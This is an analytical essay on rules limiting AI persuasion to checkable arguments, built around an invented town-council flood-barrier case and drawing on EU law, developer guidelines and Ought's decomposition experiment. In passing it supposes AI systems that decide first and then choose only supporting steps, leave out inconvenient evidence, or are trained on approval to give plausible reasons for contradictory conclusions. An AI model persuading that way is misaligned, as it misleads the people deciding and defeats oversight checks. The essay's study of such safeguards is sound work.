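# Restricting AI persuasion to claims a person can check

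## What the rule says and why it is proposed

A checkability rule allows an AI system to change a person's mind only by means that someone can check step by step, cross-examine or break into parts. The system may argue for any conclusion, but the rule restricts how it may argue. Interest in such limits has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that these models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders.

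The addressee is the person whose belief or decision the AI system is trying to change. A delegate is an expert, institution, program or second AI system that checks claims for the addressee. A step is one premise, or one inference from stated premises, small enough for someone to judge on its own. A local check is a judgement on one step, made without assessing the whole argument.

An invented example illustrates these terms, though it is not evidence of how real flood barriers or AI systems behave. A town council has nine members, none of them trained in engineering, hydrology or finance. The town's flood barrier is 45 years old, and the council can either replace it now or patch it and decide again in ten years. An AI system urges replacement now in a written argument of 40 steps. Steps 1 to 12 cover the condition of the barrier, steps 13 to 26 the chance of a flood it could not hold back,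 and steps 27 to 36 the costs of replacing, patching and flooding. In steps 37 to 40, the system weighs all this and makes its recommendation.

### Persuasion, manipulation and legitimacy

Persuasion here means influencing a person's beliefs or actions in a way that, unlike coercion, they could at least in theory resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to reduce a person's control over their decisions or make those decisions worse.

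As applied to AI, both definitions depend on the likely effect of the output, not on what the system intended. This helps anyone drafting a rule, because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all, let alone how an inspector would establish them.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses "transparent and publicly interrogable argument", from manipulation, which is covert. This distinction is close to a checkability rule, because if anyone may question an argument in public, somebody can check it.

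Legitimacy is harder to define. Roughly, influence is legitimate when it works by means that ought to move a person. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski first defines endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it is. In the usual notation, this is P_A(X | P_B(X) = p) = p. For example, if Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of 30 per cent, she would give it 30 per cent too. But people can endorse things wrongly, because they are drunk, exhausted or just mistaken. Demski therefore reserves "legitimacy" for the ideal, the reasoning that people *should* endorse. The nine councillors might all endorse the argument about the barrier even if it isn't legitimate. A checkability rule is an attempt to close this gap between what people endorse and what they should endorse.

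### Three forms of the rule

"Checkable" can mean at least three things, and each gives a different rule.

- Step-by-step verification: the AI system must set out its whole argument in steps, and every step must pass a local check. The council would receive all 40, and a single step that nobody could verify would hold up the recommendation.
- Cross-examination: the AI system may argue in whatever form it likes, but must then answer questions chosen by the addressee or an opponent, and answer them consistently. A councillor could ask why step 19 relies on only thirty years of river records, and come back to the point later from another side.
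- Decomposition: the AI system must be able to split its claim into subclaims that together settle it, and split those again until each is small enough to check. The council could open up the branch on costs and leave the others closed.

Step-by-step verification constrains the argument as delivered, cross-examination constrains how its author responds afterwards, and decomposition constrains what the author must be able to produce on demand, even if no one looks at all of it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, uses elements of both cross-examination and decomposition. An AI system that forecasts floods by recognising patterns in data might be able to answer many questions about its forecast but have no chain of steps to provide, so it could satisfy one version of the rule and break another.

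### Where the rule comes from

Nobody appears to have written the rule down in this general form and defended it under one name. Its parts come from research on overseeing AI systems, philosophical accounts of rational persuasion, and law.

In the oversight work, *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* comes closest to stating the rule directly. It proposes that AI systems produce arguments resembling proofs, while separate systems predict whether people would agree with each step. AI systems also compete to build functions that use those predictions to score how reliable an argument is. The proposal relies heavily on local checks, but its purpose is to get trustworthy answers from a very capable AI system, and limiting what such a system may say to a town council is a further idea. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* is stricter about form.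 It suggests that AI systems could help write formal proofs in moral philosophy, where people find it very hard to tell whether a position is correct.

The rule's moral basis comes from philosophy. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby for the standard view in her field, that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity for reason. If reasons make influence acceptable, it is a small step to require that people be able to inspect them.

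The rule's legal precursor is the European Union's AI Act. The 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues would prohibit subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques that distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An enforcer would have to identify a forbidden technique and link it to actual or likely harm. Under a checkability rule, the enforcer would only have to show that the claim could not be checked, even if the advice was good and nobody was harmed. This would restrict much more speech to the public than the ban, so the rule needs a stronger justification.

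Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue in *Artificial Influence* that if machines hold most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs may come to follow those of the machines, or of the few people who run them, and that some countermeasure will probably be necessary. This supports doing something about AI persuasion, but the case for requiring checkable claims in particular depends on a gap in the usual account of manipulation.

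### When a person cannot judge the argument

Manipulation is often defined as influence that gets around a person's reasoning. Blumenthal-Barby divides it into reason-bypassing influence, which works without the person's awareness, and reason-countering influence, which stirs up emotions or desires that the person notices but that conflict with their considered judgement. In both cases the person has some capacity to judge the matter, and the manipulator prevents them from using it.

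Suppose a councillor reaches step 21, where the AI system fits a statistical curve to a century of river levels to estimate a flood larger than any on record. She reads it twice, rested and in no hurry. The system hides nothing and doesn't play on her fears, but she has no idea whether it chose the right curve. It is hard to say that the argument bypassed her reasoning, because she had none on this question to bypass, but it is just as hard to say that it engaged her reasoning, because a botched version of step 21 would have looked the same to her. The bypass test doesn't settle the case, and learning more about the system's tone or tactics wouldn't help.

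The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is unclear even when people can follow the argument. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence but also shames the client's body. Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line exists at all, and point to the selective use of facts.

A statistician could probably check step 21, which is about river levels, but sending steps to experts works less well where the experts have no settled answers either. Wei Dai, commenting on a post by Davidson (2023), *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, asks whether defences of this sort can work in philosophy, where nobody has a list of statements known to be true or false, or a clear understanding of which arguments are good and which are manipulation. The flood barrier raises such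 questions too. Somewhere in steps 37 to 40, the AI system has to decide how much the safety of people living in the town in eighty years should count against taxes today, and no statistician can certify that decision.

### Could the system have convinced them of anything?

Another test applies to the conditions of the exchange rather than to what happened in the addressee's mind. Those conditions are the medium, the time allowed, the kinds of message the AI system may send and the checks on those messages. If they allow an AI system to convince anyone of any belief, they are too weak a safeguard.

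The reason is a matter of evidence. Suppose that under C the AI system can bring the council to believe that the barrier needs replacing now, and could as easily have brought it to believe that patching is the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that replacement is right, once the council finds itself convinced, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(convinced | replacement is right) / P(convinced | replacement is wrong).

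If the system succeeds equally often either way, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so the council's conviction is no evidence about the barrier. The ratio could still rise above 1 if the AI system chose to argue only for what is true, but the protection would then come entirely from the system's honesty, not from C, and there would be none if the system were dishonest.

C is unsafe under the criterion because it succeeds regardless of the conclusion. The criterion still allows effective persuasion. Universities change what many students believe, for example. A proof in geometry convinces nearly everyone who follows it, but a teacher cannot prove a false theorem to the same class as easily.

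However, the criterion can only show that C is a poor safeguard, not that it is a good one. An AI system that could never convince the council that the town has no river might still persuade it to move the date of a new barrier by a decade, and C would then be a poor safeguard even though it doesn't meet the criterion. The power to convince anyone of anything is also so extreme that perhaps no system will ever have it. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* contains a more sensitive version, in which it should be impossible to produce high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions. One such pair of arguments is enough to show that the checks are faulty.

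A council could test the checks by having its clerk ask the AI system for two 40-step arguments, the best it can make for replacing the barrier now and the best it can make for patching it. The clerk then puts both through the same checks. The conclusions must directly contradict each other, because "there are reasons to replace" and "there are reasons to wait" can both be true. If both arguments pass, the checks don't work. If only one passes, the council learns less than it might hope, because the other may not have been the best argument the system could produce.

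### The argument from lost warrant

The case so far concerns a single exchange between an AI system and the person it addresses. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), the philosopher Ari Deller argues that persuasive AI threatens the general practice of forming beliefs through argument. McKenna sets out this reasoning in detail in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026), then disputes part of it.

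Deller argues that developers can train AI systems to persuade because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them. Training for truth is harder because people often can't tell whether the argument was right. AI systems will therefore get very good at producing persuasive arguments for any conclusion, including arguments Deller calls infelicitous, whose conclusions are false or not supported by good reasons. As these pile up, they contaminate the stock of arguments from which people form beliefs, and persuasiveness stops being a sign that an argument is good.

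The result is an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop trusting the support for a belief without any reason to think the belief is false. For example, learning that a thermometer is broken undercuts a belief about the temperature that was based on its reading. Deller draws an analogy with moissanite, a gem that passes the thermal test jewellers used to identify diamonds. The mere possibility of a fake passing did little harm, but the test lost its value once factories mass-produced moissanite and the market filled with it. The argument therefore depends on how many bad arguments are actually in circulation, unlike the old sceptical argument that we might always be mistaken.

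If Deller is right, the 40 steps could convince the councillors that the barrier needs replacing, and they could be correct, but still not *know* it. A checkability rule would give them a replacement for the thermal test. According to McKenna's summary, Deller's own remedies are regulatory curbs on persuasive AI and technical work on truthful systems, so going from lost warrant to checkability extends the argument.

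McKenna accepts that the warrant is at risk but blames the volume of AI arguments. Language models make it almost effortless to produce competent arguments on every side of a question, far more than anyone could scrutinise, and since the conclusions conflict, many of the arguments must be bad. This would hold even if AI systems were no more persuasive than a skilled person. McKenna adds that intellectuals have always produced persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions. If that alone destroyed warrant, nobody could learn anything from reading them, and Deller's best reply is that human arguments are scarce. McKenna's diagnosis seems right to me only if scarcity is what preserves the warrant of human arguments, and this matters for the rule.

 

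A checkability rule applies to each argument separately and does not limit how many there are. If six interest groups each send the council 40 steps of argument, the councillors have 240 to check. McKenna doubts that regulating the product or its deployment can fix a saturated market, and that doubt applies to a rule that leaves all the checking to the recipient. A check that took little effort and was hard to fool would work better, because bad arguments would fail it however many there were.

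### Validity is one mark among dozens

The case for the rule assumes that checkability is a good stand-in for legitimacy. Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* gives the first serious reason to doubt this. It lists several dozen features that could make reasoning more trustworthy, starting with logical validity. Others are that the assumptions are credible, that the reasoning survives attempts to disprove it, that many people find it convincing once someone explains it, that its author was not working towards a fixed conclusion, and that the hypotheses considered cover all the possibilities. Some entries, such as a fair trial or a democratic process, concern institutions more than arguments.

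Demski suspects that no simple theory captures all this, though he treats this as a working assumption and says he is open to one. His example is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data that favours simpler explanations. It depends on a choice of universal computer that the theory doesn't settle, even though it looks like a complete theory of good reasoning. He expects other simple theories to have similar gaps, and concludes that AI systems and people would have to keep learning together what legitimacy is.

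Each of the three forms of the rule covers a few entries on the list. Step-by-step verification covers validity and, if the checker is competent, the credibility of the assumptions. Cross-examination comes close to testing whether an argument survives attempts to disprove it. None of them directly tests whether the AI system had settled on replacement before it began to reason, or whether the council had options besides replacing and patching. Demski also warns that a system built to maximise people's endorsement would probably exploit quirks in their judgement, and the same worry applies to a system built to maximise the number of steps that pass. He writes that ruling out many ways of manipulating people while missing some can easily be catastrophic.

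A defender of the rule can answer that it sets a minimum and was never meant to define legitimacy, so an argument that passes may still be bad for other reasons. This is fair, but it answers only half of the difficulty, because the list also includes marks that uncheckable advice can have. One is that a method has been right in many other cases and rarely wrong. If an AI system had forecast the town's floods correctly for twenty years, the council would have a good reason to listen to it without following any of the 40 steps, but under a strict checkability rule that reason would not count.

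## Writing the rule: what must be checkable, and by whom

Anyone drafting a checkability rule has to decide what must be checkable, what standard it must meet, who checks, whether anyone actually has to check, and how to treat appeals to values and emotion. Lawmakers have already faced most of these choices in advertising. Under Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006), an advertisement that compares a product with a competitor's must objectively compare "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features" of the two. The directive doesn't define "verifiable", so the courts had to work out its meaning.

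In January 2004 the Belgian supermarket chain Colruyt wrote to its customers that a family spending €100 a week in its stores had saved between €366 and €1,129 over the past year compared with other supermarkets, and between €155 and €293 compared with discounters and wholesalers such as Aldi and Lidl. Colruyt took these figures from its own price index, for which it compared 18,000 prices in other stores every day. The letter didn't list the products. Lidl sued, arguing among other things that nobody could verify the claim, and a Brussels court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court's ruling, *Lidl Belgium GmbH & Co. KG v Etablissementen Franz Colruyt NV* (2006), interprets an earlier version of the directive with the same wording.

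### What has to be checkable

The narrowest rule covers only facts, such as prices, dates and the measured thickness of a steel gate. Two inspectors will usually agree on these, so the rule is easy to enforce. But it still allows an AI system to reason badly from accurate facts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further. It held that the general price level, the yearly saving and the validity of the method Colruyt used to calculate them were verifiable, as were individual prices. Its one precondition was that people must be able to identify each product from the advertisement, because nobody can verify the price of an unknown item. For the flood barrier, a rule on this model would cover inferences as well as facts. The AI system would have to name the river gauge and the years of data behind the curve in step 21, and show how it fitted the curve.

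A rule could instead require each claim to cite a document that contains it. The main argument for this rule is that the council's clerk could check compliance in a day or two without any training in hydrology. Its weakness is that a claim copied faithfully from a poor study would pass.

The most demanding version of the rule also covers the choice of evidence, to catch true statements that mislead when put together. The checker then has to know what the system left out, which may take as much work as writing the argument. The Court handled this problem under the separate ban on misleading advertising. For example, an advertisement about a chain's prices in general may mislead if it conceals that the comparison covered only a sample of products. A drafter could do the same and leave selective evidence to a second rule.

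It is less clear whether the rule should also cover the reasoning that actually led the system to favour replacement. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, deliberately leave such reasoning out. They cite research showing that language models' explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers, and conclude that trust should rest on evidence that others can verify independently. On this view, the council needn't care why the system prefers replacement, as long as the 40 steps are sound.

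Anthropic asks for more from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its guiding document for them, says that Claude's visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that drives its final behaviour. This is worth asking for because a system that settled on replacement first and then searched for 40 sound steps to support it would have had a strong reason to discard the steps that pointed the other way. But an inspector can check step 21 against river records and has no similar way to check a claim about the system's motives, so enforceable rules will probably have to cover only the argument itself.

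### True, valid or merely plausible

Truth is the natural standard for measurements and prices, but not for forecasts, because nobody can establish today whether a river will overtop its flood barrier in the next thirty years. At most, a checker can confirm that the AI system derived its probability estimate properly from sound records.

Validity is easier to judge. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and people who disagree about the premises can often agree on whether the inference is valid. But a valid argument can start from a false premise. If step 3 were the false claim that half the steel in the barrier had rusted away, every later step could follow from the ones before it and the recommendation could still be wrong.

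A plausibility standard requires only that a reasonable reader find the step convincing. It has the advantages of covering forecasts and contested judgements as well as facts, and of being something the councillors can apply without help. A loosely worded rule also tends to end up as a plausibility standard. In 2021 the AI researcher Beth Barnes imagined a near future in which governments regulate for "explainable AI" but never define well enough what makes an explanation correct, so developers train their systems to give reasons that merely sound plausible.

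The scenario is a conjecture, but Deller's point that it is easier to train for persuasion than for truth makes it believable.

A plausibility test may provide little evidence that a step is sound, as some invented figures show. Suppose the councillors are 80 per cent confident in step 21 before they read its explanation. If they would accept 95 per cent of sound explanations and 90 per cent of botched ones, accepting this one should raise their confidence to about 81 per cent. A hydrologist who also starts at 80 per cent, but would accept 95 per cent of sound explanations and only 20 per cent of botched ones, should end up 95 per cent confident. The difference comes from how often bad steps fail the test, and a rule drafted only as "explain" or "give reasons" doesn't require a test that they would fail.

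### Who does the checking

The Brussels court asked whether consumers must be able to verify a comparison themselves, or whether it is enough that third parties can. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the directive doesn't specify who must be able to verify a claim, or under what conditions. Since the directive is also meant to protect competitors and the general public, the judges saw no reason to limit verification to consumers. They also held that an advertiser needn't publish its proof before the advertisement appears, as long as it can produce that proof quickly.

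The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Colruyt could not keep its price data to itself until someone took it to court. If an advertisement leaves out the details of a comparison, the advertiser must tell the people it addresses where and how they can readily examine those details. They should generally be able to do the check themselves, but in exceptional cases, when it takes a skill they lack, they may have someone else do it. The Court returned to the subject in *Lidl v Vierzon Distribution* (2010). Bengani (2011), in *Is comparison of the non-verifiable misleading comparative advertising?*, read the judgment as setting a stricter requirement, under which the advertisement has to describe the competing products clearly enough for consumers to identify them and test the prices.

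One reason to have the addressee do the checking is that she then doesn't have to trust anyone else, and she really makes the decision herself. But none of the nine councillors is an engineer, so the Court's exception would usually apply. If a councillor had to be able to check every step herself, the AI system could say very little about flood statistics.

Using delegates removes this limit, but people must then trust whoever selects and pays them. Colruyt's letter advertised that an independent quality-control body had certified the price index, and the Court's answer on verifiability makes no exception for certified figures. The European Union's directive requires any authority that decides complaints to be composed so that its impartiality is not in doubt. A drafter could require the same of delegates, and could also let opponents do the check, as the Court did. A residents' group that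 wants to patch the barrier has a strong motive to find the weak step, while a consultant on a fixed fee may not.

The delegate can also be a program. Bowers and Ludäscher's framework, TAIR ("Trustworthy AI Results"), would require every AI system to return its answer with an evidence structure, which an outsider can use to test the answer without trusting the system. Checking this evidence should be much easier than producing it. If the user challenges the answer, the system fills the gaps in further rounds. The form of the evidence depends on the subject and on who is asking, since a lay user, an expert and an auditor need different things.

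In one example, a user asks a language model whether N = 474,397,531 is a prime number. The model first writes a short program that finds no divisors, but a sceptic has to trust the program. It then produces a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 (here 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and a number a that meets two conditions. When divided by N, a^(N−1) must leave a remainder of 1, and a^((N−1)/p) must not for any prime factor p. Anyone can repeat these five calculations, and the user can then demand a machine-checked proof.

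Bowers and Ludäscher's second example is closer to the council's position. It concerns an American lawsuit over whether a disability campaigner may sue a hotel where she never intended to stay. The model turns 164 pages of legal briefs into a map of 40 arguments, with 52 links where one argument attacks another and 40 where one supports another. It then writes a script that confirms that all 92 links join arguments on the map. This check is much weaker than the Pratt certificate, because a map full of misread precedents would also pass. The example does include a warning that legal accuracy requires an expert.

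The script also reports that the attacks are consistent with the order in which the lawyers filed their briefs, but the version printed in the paper never compares the dates. It looks up which briefs each attack involves and then prints a tick regardless of what it finds. Someone would have to read a program before a council could rely on it as its delegate.

### Whether anyone has to check

A rule can require that someone check the argument, or only that someone be able to check it. The European Union chose the weaker requirement for advertising. Under its directive, a court or authority can order an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, within a short period if the claim is a comparison, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. It can also stop an unlawful advertisement without proof that anyone lost money or that the advertiser was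 negligent. Member states don't have to vet advertisements systematically in advance, and because most claims are never challenged, the system takes few resources to run. Advertisers still have a reason to keep evidence for every claim if they can't predict which ones will be challenged.

The same approach is riskier for a flood barrier, because a council that has spent its budget on one can't undo the purchase, whereas a shopper whom Colruyt misled could go to Lidl the following week. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for requiring a check beforehand. Checking a random sample is a compromise that takes less work, but if one of the 40 steps is bad, checking ten will find it only a quarter of the time.

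The European Union instead bans manipulative AI through its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply the Act's prohibitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even where nobody intended to manipulate, which makes it similar to the advertising rules. The guidelines have less legal force than the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the February 2025 draft as neither binding nor authoritative.

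Under the advertising directive, an authority can reject a factual claim solely because evidence for it is missing, whereas an authority enforcing Article 5 of the AI Act has to find manipulation. That would be hard if an AI system presented step 21 openly and calmly. A rule modelled on the advertising directive would let the authority ask the developer for the river data and the reasons for choosing that curve, and count a failure to provide them against the developer.

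### Values and emotion

Advertising law mostly avoids value judgements. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that comparisons must be *objective* in order to exclude those that rest on the author's subjective assessment, and prices don't raise that problem. The council can't avoid value judgements this way, because it has to weigh the safety of future residents against taxes today.

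A drafter could forbid the AI system from making any value judgements. The system would then set out the facts and leave steps 37 to 40 to the councillors. This keeps the moral decision with the people the town elected, but deprives them of help with the part they may find hardest.

Another option is to let the system use value judgements if it states them as premises and shows what depends on them. Suppose that a new barrier costs €40 million whenever the town builds it, that patching the old one for ten years costs €8 million, and that the expected flood damage during those years is €10 million. If the council patches now and replaces later, the total cost in today's terms is 18 + 40/(1 + r)^10 million euros, where r is the yearly discount rate for future costs and the damage is not discounted. This is less than €40 million only if r is above about 6.2 per cent. An accountant can verify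 that replacing now is cheaper at 3 per cent and patching first is cheaper at 7, even though no expert can verify which rate is right. The councillors can then see how the rate affects the result and choose it themselves.

Emotional appeals are harder to write a rule for, because fear of a flood isn't a premise that someone can check. A flat ban would be easy to apply but would exclude appeals that draw attention to things that matter. Askell and colleagues permit Claude to appeal to emotions or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant", but not to use appeals to self-interest to convince people that something is true. Under this test, the system could show the council a genuine photograph of the town's last great flood if the water reached the height predicted in the argument. It couldn't try to make a councillor believe that the barrier is failing by telling her that voters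 will punish her for a flood. A checker can confirm that the photograph is accurate, but will find it much harder to confirm that the fear it causes is in proportion to the risk.

### What developers ask of their own systems

Under Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should use only legitimate means to change people's minds, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. The constitution forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Technically true statements and selective emphasis count as deception if Claude uses them to create a false impression. The constitution defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Claude should also encourage people to think independently, partly because it talks to so many of them that nudging them towards its own views could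 affect society.

These honesty standards don't require an argument to be checkable. If Claude believed the 40 steps, stated its uncertainty accurately and argued well, it would meet them even if no councillor could follow step 21 and no delegate was available. The standards also cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't count as a lie, though other parts of the constitution limit harmful uses. A lobbyist could ask for the best possible case for a new barrier and send it to the council under his own name. Whoever writes a checkability rule has to decide whether it covers this, since the councillors would be reading the same 40 steps whether Claude sincerely asserted them or wrote them for the lobbyist.

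Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they say rules make more sense in some cases, such as when errors would do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Advice on a town's flood defences meets the first condition and perhaps the second, so there is a case for a checkability rule here even under Anthropic's approach.

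*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the formal framework for model behaviour at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presents the February 2025 revision, describes a principle named "Seek the truth together", under which models should empower users to make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. As described there, the principle doesn't require checkability either, because it limits the purpose of the influence, and a system with no agenda could still give advice that nobody can check. OpenAI adds that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, within limits they can't change. A checkability requirement would protect the council only if it were one of those limits, because otherwise the company that deployed the system could switch it off.

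### Judging influence by its effects

A regulator could also measure where people's views end up, rather than check the steps that led there. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard of good influence. In these polls, researchers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask for their views again. If conversations with an AI system shift people's views in roughly the same way, that counts in the system's favour. People who disagree about tax policy can accept this test as long as they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind.

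The study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 people to one of six models that were current in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They assigned three quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and the rest to chat about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, this group's average shifts correlated positively with those in the earlier polls, and the correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.02 for the general political questions and 0.01 for those about chatbots). There was no evidence of this correlation in the travel group.

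The results of the AI conversations only partly matched those of the deliberative polls. Opinions moved closer together in the polls but were slightly further apart after the conversations, although the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish this change from the one in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar results don't prove that similar processes caused them, and advise developers not to train models to score well on the test.

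Unlike a step-by-step rule, this test could approve a system whose advice is good but uncheckable. It is less useful for a single decision, because the town would have to run a deliberative poll on its own barrier for comparison, and a bad argument for replacement would move the councillors in the same direction as a good one. The test suits a regulator monitoring a widely used system across many subjects, and it could run alongside a checkability rule.

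### Two draft clauses for the flood barrier

A strict clause might read:

> An AI system may recommend a decision on the flood barrier only in a written argument made up of separate steps. Before the council votes, a qualified person appointed by the council and independent of the system's developer must confirm every fact, source and inference. The system must state each value judgement as a separate premise and show which alternatives to it would reverse the recommendation. The system may not appeal to emotion.

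This clause lets the system tell the council that replacement is cheaper at any discount rate below about 6 per cent, once an accountant has confirmed the arithmetic. If the hydrologist can't confirm the curve in step 21, the system can't recommend anything, even if the curve is right. Twenty years of accurate forecasts wouldn't change that unless the drafter added an exception, such as a licence based on tested reliability. Yet the clause permits an argument of 40 true steps that leaves out an inconvenient inspection report. It also covers only recommendations, so a skilful system might steer the council just by choosing how to answer the council's questions.

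A loose clause might read:

> An AI system that recommends a decision on the flood barrier must, on request, give reasons that a councillor can understand and would consider reasonable.

This clause lets the council hear a forecast that no available expert can verify, which may be the best advice it could get. It also permits an error at step 21 of an argument, if the step is in plain English, a frightening photograph of another town's flood, if no councillor recognises the place, and an unstated discount rate. A developer could comply by training the system on councillors' approval, and the same system could then give acceptable reasons for replacing the barrier one day and for patching it the next. Two duties from advertising law would make this harder. The developer would have to tell the councillors where to examine the records behind each factual claim, and the council could treat a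 claim as false if the developer failed to produce evidence for it.

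## Splitting an argument into steps and judging each one

Decomposition begins with a claim precise enough for people to agree on what would make it true. The arguer splits the claim into subclaims, and keeps splitting those until a checker could settle each remaining one with a document, a measurement or a short calculation. Each checker then receives one step and the evidence for it, and little or nothing else. If the step is a subclaim that was not split further, the checker compares it with the evidence. Otherwise, the checker assumes that the subclaims are true and judges whether the claim they support follows. Finally, someone combines the verdicts.

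Part of the argument for a new flood barrier might look like this:

```
The council should replace the flood barrier now.
├── The barrier is in poor condition. (steps 1–12)
├── A flood above the barrier has about a 10% chance
│   in the next ten years. (steps 13–26)
│   ├── The chance in any one year is about 1%.
│   │   ├── The river gauge readings are accurate.
│   │   ├── The curve in step 21 suits those readings.
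│   │   └── The curve gives a yearly chance of about 1%.
│   └── Floods in different years are independent.
├── Replacing now costs less than patching first. (steps 27–36)
└── The extra safety is worth higher taxes today. (steps 37–40)
```

One checker can judge the link between the yearly chance and the ten-year chance without any river data. If each year carries a 1 per cent chance and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, so the link holds. The hydrologist who judges the curve doesn't need to know what a barrier costs, and if nobody tells him which recommendation the curve supports, his opinion of local taxes can't easily affect his verdict. Judging the top link is harder because the checker must notice what the list leaves out, such as a third option besides replacing and patching.

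The split can also be faulty. *VetScore* (2026) describes an automatic method for checking long answers to veterinary questions and reports a manual inspection of 120 of the method's splits. Eleven (9 per cent) had faults, mostly minor. In five, the subclaims slightly changed the meaning of the original. If "the gates are corroded" became "the gates have failed", the checker would be judging a claim the AI system never made.

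### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organisation Ought tested this procedure and published the results in 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. People wrote and checked the arguments, so the experiment didn't test AI systems.

In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from short quotations and, in the longest version, subclaims. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Judges saw one step, without the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold.

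Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges assessed whether quotations supported a subclaim, while others assessed whether the main claim followed if all the subclaims were true. The depth 2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average.

At least four people judged each step in the 49 arguments that Ought analysed in detail. A step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates, such as the median, was above a threshold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. For the results in the table, Ought chose the percentile and threshold at each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

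| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim had little basis for assessing it, and their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. Evidence helped, but someone who rejected every depth-2 argument would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the judges' 69 per cent is a modest gain. The experiment also doesn't establish that subclaims helped, because the results at depths 1 and 2 are close and some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

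Even these figures are probably optimistic, since Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. At depth 2 it used the first percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent, so a step passed only if almost every judge gave it more than 23 per cent. With the median judge and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were mostly above 50 per cent even for claims the experts had written to be false.

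Ought then examined the errors at a middle setting, where nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine false claims, and overly complicated steps also contributed to eight of the nine. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the excitement was about its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which are poorly suited to showing that evidence is missing.

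True claims failed for other reasons. The experts' own mistakes contributed to eight of the twelve failures, and in six the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. For example, one review described a woman's run of small humiliations in a paragraph that was favourable to the film when read as a whole, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, so a few short quotations couldn't show that the paragraph was favourable.

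Ought listed several further limits. Its own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited two layers and needed only short inferences from the text. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, though Ought excluded judgements when people reported that this had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. The council's 40-step argument would be almost ten times as long as the ones Ought tested, with much harder inferences, and the experiment doesn't show that decomposition would work at that length.

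### Later tests with people and language models

Ought hoped eventually to test arguments five layers deep, but no one seems to have published a repetition at that depth. Later studies have tested parts of the idea.

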